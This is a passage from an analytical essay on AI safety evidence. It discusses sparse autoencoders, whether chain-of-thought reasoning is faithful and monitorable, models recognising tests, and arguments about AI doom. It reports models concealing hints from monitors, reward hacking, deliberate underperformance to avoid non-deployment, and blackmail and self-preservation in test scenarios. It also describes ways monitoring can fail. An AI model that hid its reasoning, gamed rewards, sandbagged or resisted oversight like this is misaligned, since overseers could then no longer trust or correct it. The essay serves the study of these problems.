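| Independent test | Mixed results from larger SAEs | Possible where the true features are known | Easy, but nobody in the exchange reported running it | Passed, but simpler methods passed too |
| Specificity | Low | Low | Fair: names tasks where the gap should shrink | Low |
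| Room to hide | Very large | Large | Large until someone runs the test | Large |
| Fit with other evidence | Fair | Fair: does not explain the lost information | Fair: does not explain the lost information | Good |
| Cost to the theory | Small if larger SAEs find them, large if nothing can | Moderate | Moderate | Large |
| Conduct after failed searches | Good | Good | No search yet | Good |

The claim that features are missing resembles Le Verrier's ring of small bodies, each too faint to see. The claim has independent support, because larger SAEs find new features and SAEs missed rare ones in artificial data. But it is a poor explanation for a failure on a common concept unless someone can say which feature is missing and how large an SAE would have to be to find it. Nobody in these exchanges made such a prediction about harmful intent.

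The reply about the model's own concept is the most worth testing because it predicts where SAE probes should do better and can be tested mostly with existing data and methods. Astronomers had a similar reason to look for Neptune, since a quick search could settle whether it was there.

The discovery reply has the most evidence behind it, but those who make it must give up the most. Nanda recalled that people had hoped SAEs would find unexpected things and provide a complete set of clearly defined concepts. Marks said he had always treated SAEs as a kind of "fancy clustering", so he gives up little. He agreed that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's thinking should now be much less optimistic.

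### SAE research since the DeepMind result

In March 2025, DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic SAE research and turned to other topics, such as how two models differ. The team thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it did not call them useless and kept them as a tool for investigating strange behaviour. DeepMind also published a technical paper that year on Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its SAE collection.

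Improving SAEs has proved difficult. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released over about 14 months and found that probing results trended only slightly upward, which could have been chance. Smith and colleagues were more hopeful about one of the newest designs, the Matryoshka SAE, because it reduced some known defects. But it was among the three types that missed most of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

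By 2026, much of the work was about telling good SAEs from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three partly random versions and report the difference on each test. Chanin wants larger test sets, and cites a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. Until researchers can explain that disagreement, they cannot assume that a feature found in one run belongs to the model rather than the SAE.

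## When is it fair to reply that the test measured the wrong thing?

Someone who says that researchers steered with the wrong feature accepts the experiment and blames one choice in it. A broader reply is that the experiment could not have answered the question. This is sometimes correct, as when Davis's reviewer said that a 3,800-litre tank could not show whether neutrinos existed. But people can say the same about any unwelcome result, so it matters whether they can describe a better test and will accept its outcome.

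Three replies of this kind are common in debates about AI safety:

- **Written reasoning.** Models often leave out what led them to an answer. The reply is that this happens mainly when a model can answer without reasoning in writing.
- **Recognised tests.** A model behaves well in a safety test. The reply is that it knew it was in a test.
- **Capability.** The dangers that some researchers predicted have not appeared. The reply is that models are not capable enough yet.

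The reply about written reasoning defends a safety method against bad results, while the other two replies defend a warning against reassuring results and are harder to test.

### Hints that models leave out

Most recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers hope to find signs of misbehaviour in it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported in March 2025 that a second model that reads this reasoning can be far better at catching cheating on programming tasks than one that is given only the actions and outputs.

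A model's stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic cast doubt on whether models' reasoning is faithful in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. According to Jia and Mu's summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time.

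Similar findings from 2023 had already prompted a defence in the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, which describes one of those experiments as refuting a naive picture where a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. A model could rely on its reasoning without recording every influence on its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. In three small models, at least 80% of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that did not mention it. They then sampled many attempts at each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the chance over sixteen attempts was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They took the increase as a sign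 that much of the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful.

But this chance increases with the number of attempts unless the model always or never mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in 13% of attempts has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Someone monitoring a model usually sees one attempt, and this model would leave out the hint 87% of the time. Extra attempts also hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer.

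### Harder hints

Another defence leads to a clearer prediction. A model produces text one token at a time and can do only limited computation for each token, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a model needs such a calculation to use a hint, the calculation should appear in its reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in August 2025. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell they had used the clues. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* says that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect that it had used the clue.

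Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported a similar result in July 2025, but only for Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated that experiment on eleven models from six families. They gave each model 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly by itself, and added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Simple hints stated that answer in metadata, while complex hints gave an arithmetic expression that the model had to work out to find it.

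The main measure is the share of questions on which a model follows the hint without mentioning it, minus the share on which it picks the same answer when given no hint. For simple hints, this ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always said so.

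This is good independent support because the prediction came before the tests and held for models from several companies. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 0.17, though it received a different kind of complex hint. Three open models concealed so little with simple hints that there was little left to reduce.

The reason for the result is less certain. A model may ignore a complex hint because it cannot work it out, or because it is less willing to use a hint once it has to reason about it openly. Dhoot and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations. They also tested five kinds of hint and found no correlation between how much written reasoning helped a model work out a hint and how often the model mentioned it. Opus 4.8, for instance, could solve most multiplication hints almost as well without writing anything. If models concealed hints whenever they could, concealment should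 have been common when they could use a hint without writing out their reasoning. But the rate at which models followed complex hints without mentioning them never exceeded 30% for any model or kind of hint.

Other experiments also suggest that written reasoning matters more on hard questions. Jia and Mu took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B followed the false step to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school mathematics, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The mathematics problems used different kinds of false step, but the gap between the other two sets remained when the kinds were the same. The higher rates on harder questions could partly be because a model is easier to mislead when it is unsure. The experiment shows that the reasoning affects the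 answer, but not that the reasoning mentions everything else that affects it.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares how early a probe can read a model's final answer from its activations with how early a monitor can read it from its written reasoning. A large gap suggests the model had already settled on its answer and was writing reasoning for show. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on general-knowledge questions but only 0.012 on difficult science questions.

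### When training changes what models mention

If models are open about using hints out of habit rather than necessity, training could change that. Dhoot and colleagues saw signs of this in OLMo-3, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, it followed hints most often and was most open about it. After the next stage, in which it learned from comparisons of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often but concealed them more.

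Google found a larger effect when it analysed an existing small training run. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut that the developers did not intend) had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| | Change during training |
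|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the last two rows describe the same solutions, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while acknowledged ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

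This result limits the claim about hard tasks but does not refute it. A model that has to calculate a hint must write down the calculation, but a model can take a shortcut in a program without writing that it is one. A task can therefore be hard while the part a monitor needs to see is easy. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a Science News article, summarises other recent research as suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

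The claim also depends on how models work. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of written steps. A model that can do longer calculations internally has less need to write them down, so researchers would have to repeat the tests with much harder hints.

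Even where the reply succeeds, it defends a weaker claim. Chen and colleagues had asked whether reasoning is faithful, but METR asked whether it contains enough information to catch a model using a clue. A monitor could catch this even if the reasoning were misleading in other ways. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives an example in which a monitor easily detected that an expert's supposed opinion had changed a model's answers. It concludes that such success need not mean that anyone can find a specific mechanism inside the model that produced the change.

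*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justifies it differently each time. A company that accepts this evidence can still use written reasoning to catch complicated misbehaviour, but it should not treat the reasoning as a full explanation of what the model did.

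### Did the model recognise the test?

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation, such as a job where it could falsify records to avoid a penalty, and count how often it misbehaves. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave well only because it thinks someone is checking.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a model can tell safety training from training on ordinary tasks, it can earn high rewards by respecting safety rules only during safety training. By this argument, training can produce such a model, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular model behaves this way.

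The easiest thing to measure is how often a model writes that it may be in a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI measured this over a part of o3's training that rewarded ability and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never wrote this in tests of ability. Earlier research on o3 had shown that such remarks affected how often it misbehaved.

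In one test, o3 learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored too high on a set of questions, so it had a reason to do badly on purpose. Its remarks about evaluation became more common in this test as training went on, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. The model thought about the evaluation more when it could gain from failing, and not simply because it was getting better at noticing tests, since both versions told it that it was being tested.

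Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted what they call metagaming, a broader category that includes any thoughts about rewards, grading or monitoring that are not part of the situation described to the model. They compared o3 late in this training with the version OpenAI released, which had also received safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
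| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In these two tests, misbehaviour and metagaming rose or fell together. If models behaved well mainly because they were thinking about who might be checking, misbehaviour should have fallen when metagaming rose. A model that thinks about a test may still misbehave, partly because it may guess wrongly what the test rewards. For example, it might realise that researchers are testing its alignment and conclude that they want it to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

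But the first row has more than one possible explanation. The released model may have stopped thinking about the test, or it may have only stopped writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya said they were still working on a way to tell the two apart. This problem is connected to the dispute over written reasoning, because recognising a test may take so little computation that it leaves no trace in the text.

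Researchers can check whether recognising a test affected a model's behaviour by changing the model's internal activations. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described the results in the model's 2025 system card, the company's published report on its abilities and safety tests. The researchers suppressed directions in the activations that were associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is better evidence than counting the model's remarks about being tested, because it doesn't require the model to write anything. But suppressing directions can damage a model in other ways, so researchers also need to suppress unrelated directions by the same amount and check that misbehaviour rises less.

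Another approach is to look at ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with its programming agent and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The rates in the invented tests were hundreds of times higher. The samples are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that good behaviour in those tests is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Developers could instead build tests from real conversations, or look for misbehaviour in those conversations.

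Critics who attribute a result to the model recognizing the test must also accept a consequence for tests that models fail. As a made-up example, suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time.

| | Dangerous model passes | Odds that the model is dangerous after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It usually recognises the test | 90% of the time | Multiplied by 0.95 | Multiplied by 2 |
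| It does not recognise the test | 40% of the time | Multiplied by 0.42 | Multiplied by 12 |

If a dangerous model would usually recognise the test, a pass is almost no evidence of safety, but a failure is also much weaker evidence of danger. Someone who dismisses every pass and treats every failure as strong evidence of danger is therefore being inconsistent, because the first judgement assumes that a dangerous model would usually recognise the test and the second assumes that it usually wouldn't. This doesn't apply if safe models never fail the test, since a single failure would then be conclusive.

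The reply is fair when critics say which tests the model recognised and predict what would happen if it had not recognised them. Test recognition was a reasonable guess for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later experiments partly supported it. The reply is much weaker when critics apply it to every good result and add that the recognition leaves no trace, because hidden recognition, like Cavendish's phlogiston, would then fit whatever researchers found.

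### Not capable enough yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI trained by anything like current methods would acquire strange goals, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone in pursuing them. Today's chatbots are mostly friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained them to seem friendly, so their behavior is little evidence of the chatbots' goals, and that the real danger comes only when an AI is powerful enough to win.

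Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nobody can test such a theory. They have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should make predictions about weaker systems too, and that it is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it does not. They do not demand proof from an existing hostile superintelligence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that models this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and have treated each new piece of evidence as compatible with what they had always said.

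Barnett and colleagues argue against discounting friendly behaviour by imagining a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison is of limited help because we know from long experience that coworkers almost never poison people, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI. Also, a coworker usually chooses to bake, whereas companies train chatbots to be pleasant.

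One reader of the essay's crosspost on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. Theoretical arguments can justify taking a danger seriously before anyone has seen it. A claim can also be true long before anyone can test it directly. The neutrino, for example, was proposed more than twenty years before it was detected. But a theory that had succeeded elsewhere implied how hard the neutrino would be to detect, whereas nobody has derived how capable an AI must be before it stops being friendly.

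Another defence is that evidence favours one theory over another only if the two predict different things. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that they expected chatbots to be mostly friendly at this stage, just as Barnett and colleagues would. If so, friendly chatbots don't favour either side. The reasoning is valid, but it applies only if the pessimists' theory implied friendly chatbots. If the theory would have fitted hostile ones equally well, it divided its probability between the two outcomes and deserves less credit than a theory that clearly predicted friendly ones.

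### What did people predict in advance?

Some warnings about AI long predate the models that now provide evidence about them. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed reward hacking among five practical problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

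The prediction about reward hacking has done best. Simple game-playing programs already did it in 2016, so the open question was whether much more capable systems would still do it. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) notes that many cases of powerful reasoning models exploiting the way their tasks were specified have been publicised since late 2024. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes a Palisade Research experiment in which models had to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they differed in more than capability.

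However, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (December 2026) covered a more recent report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This supports Barnett and colleagues' expectation that developers will notice problems and fix them in later versions. It counts against the prediction that cheating would keep growing with capability, but not against the weaker prediction that cheating would be a problem.

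Experiments give Omohundro's prediction some support. Yudkowsky and Soares cite tests in which Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. But the scenarios were invented, so the models may have recognised them as tests or acted out a familiar story. Pessimists who dismiss good behaviour in invented scenarios should be equally cautious about bad behaviour in them.

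Bostrom's treacherous turn is the hardest to check, because it implies that a dangerous AI looks friendly until it is strong. O3's reasoning about monitoring shows that models can consider whether someone will catch them, which such an AI would need to do, but a model can do this without planning to turn on people.

A link between ordinary cheating and wider hostility would be more informative. Researchers at Anthropic reported such a link in 2025, after models that had learned to hack their rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this result with openly available models. Those models learned to cheat consistently, which led to extreme misbehaviour in some tests but not reliably across all of them.

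Barnett and colleagues accommodate awkward evidence in two ways. They say that blackmail, cheating and antisemitic outbursts are typical human behaviour, so these cases support a theory of "human drives" over one of alien drives. They also set aside the strange things models do in response to unusual inputs such as jailbreaks, on the grounds that a superintelligence would not face inputs chosen to trip it up. They do not say what a model would have to do in ordinary use for them to call its drives alien. Whether a model's motives are human or alien may also matter less than they suggest. Baum's paper explains one incident, in which a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, by the rewards used in training, without appealing to either kind of drive.

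### Where is the threshold?

Pessimists could make their reply about capability testable by saying roughly where they expect the danger to begin. Suppose someone divides the path from today's AI to superintelligence into ten steps and thinks that, if the theory is true, serious attempts to seize power are equally likely to begin at any of them. If five steps pass without such an attempt, the odds on the theory should halve. After eight, they should be a fifth of their starting value. These figures are invented, but any forecast of this kind loses support as models improve and no attempt occurs. A pessimist who keeps moving the threshold to just above the best current model never has to lower the odds.

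An explanation for why a search has found nothing becomes weaker as the search continues, as in Bamford's imagined history of Uranus. The claim that models were not capable enough to show the danger was strong when they could barely write a paragraph, but it is weaker now that they can carry out long projects and attack computer systems, unless the danger requires abilities well beyond these.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. They argue that an alignment method tested only in the first period has to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no sharp line between the two. They compare future AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot take over the world. If AI passes through a long stage like this, people will see survivable failures and learn from them.

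This disagreement is more useful than the argument about falsifiability because the two sides expect different things from AI of intermediate power. If there is no sharp line, models that could resist control in some circumstances should sometimes try to, and developers should be able to correct them. If dangerous models wait until they can win, such attempts should be rare and come from models that misjudge their chances. Both sides could publish forecasts of how often these attempts will happen and whether corrections will last into the next generation.

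### How the replies differ

The ratings on the six historical features are again judgments, and nobody in these disputes has made them.

| | Reasoning is informative on hard tasks | The model recognised the test | Models are not capable enough yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test | Mostly passed, on eleven models | Partly passed, on a few models | Possible for trends, but not yet for the main claim |
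| Specificity | Fair: says which tasks should reveal more | Fair if critics name the tests, otherwise low | Low: no threshold |
| Room to hide | Moderate, and smaller with each new test | Large, since recognition may be unspoken | Very large until someone names a threshold |
| Fit with other evidence | Good for complex hints, poor after training that penalises the reasoning | Mixed: models also misbehave in tests they recognise | Mixed: some predicted problems appeared, and some have shrunk |
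| Cost to the theory | Large: reasoning no longer has to be faithful | None | None |
| Conduct after failed searches | Good | Good among those who run the tests | Disputed |

The bottom two rows need some explanation. Defenders of written reasoning accepted a narrower claim, and some of the best evidence about the method's limits comes from people who want to use it. With the other two replies, a critic can say that a model recognised a test or is still too weak and keep the original warning unchanged. That doesn't make the replies wrong, because Le Verrier also left Newton's theory unchanged when he proposed Neptune, which existed, and Vulcan, which did not. But it does make them easy to repeat after every reassuring result.

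"Disputed" reflects a disagreement about history that readers could partly settle. Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their theory to fit new evidence, but Barnett and colleagues' essay does not compare dated predictions with later results. Readers could collect what both sides wrote before 2020, ask people who don't know the outcomes to judge what each passage implied about systems like today's, and then compare those judgments with what happened.
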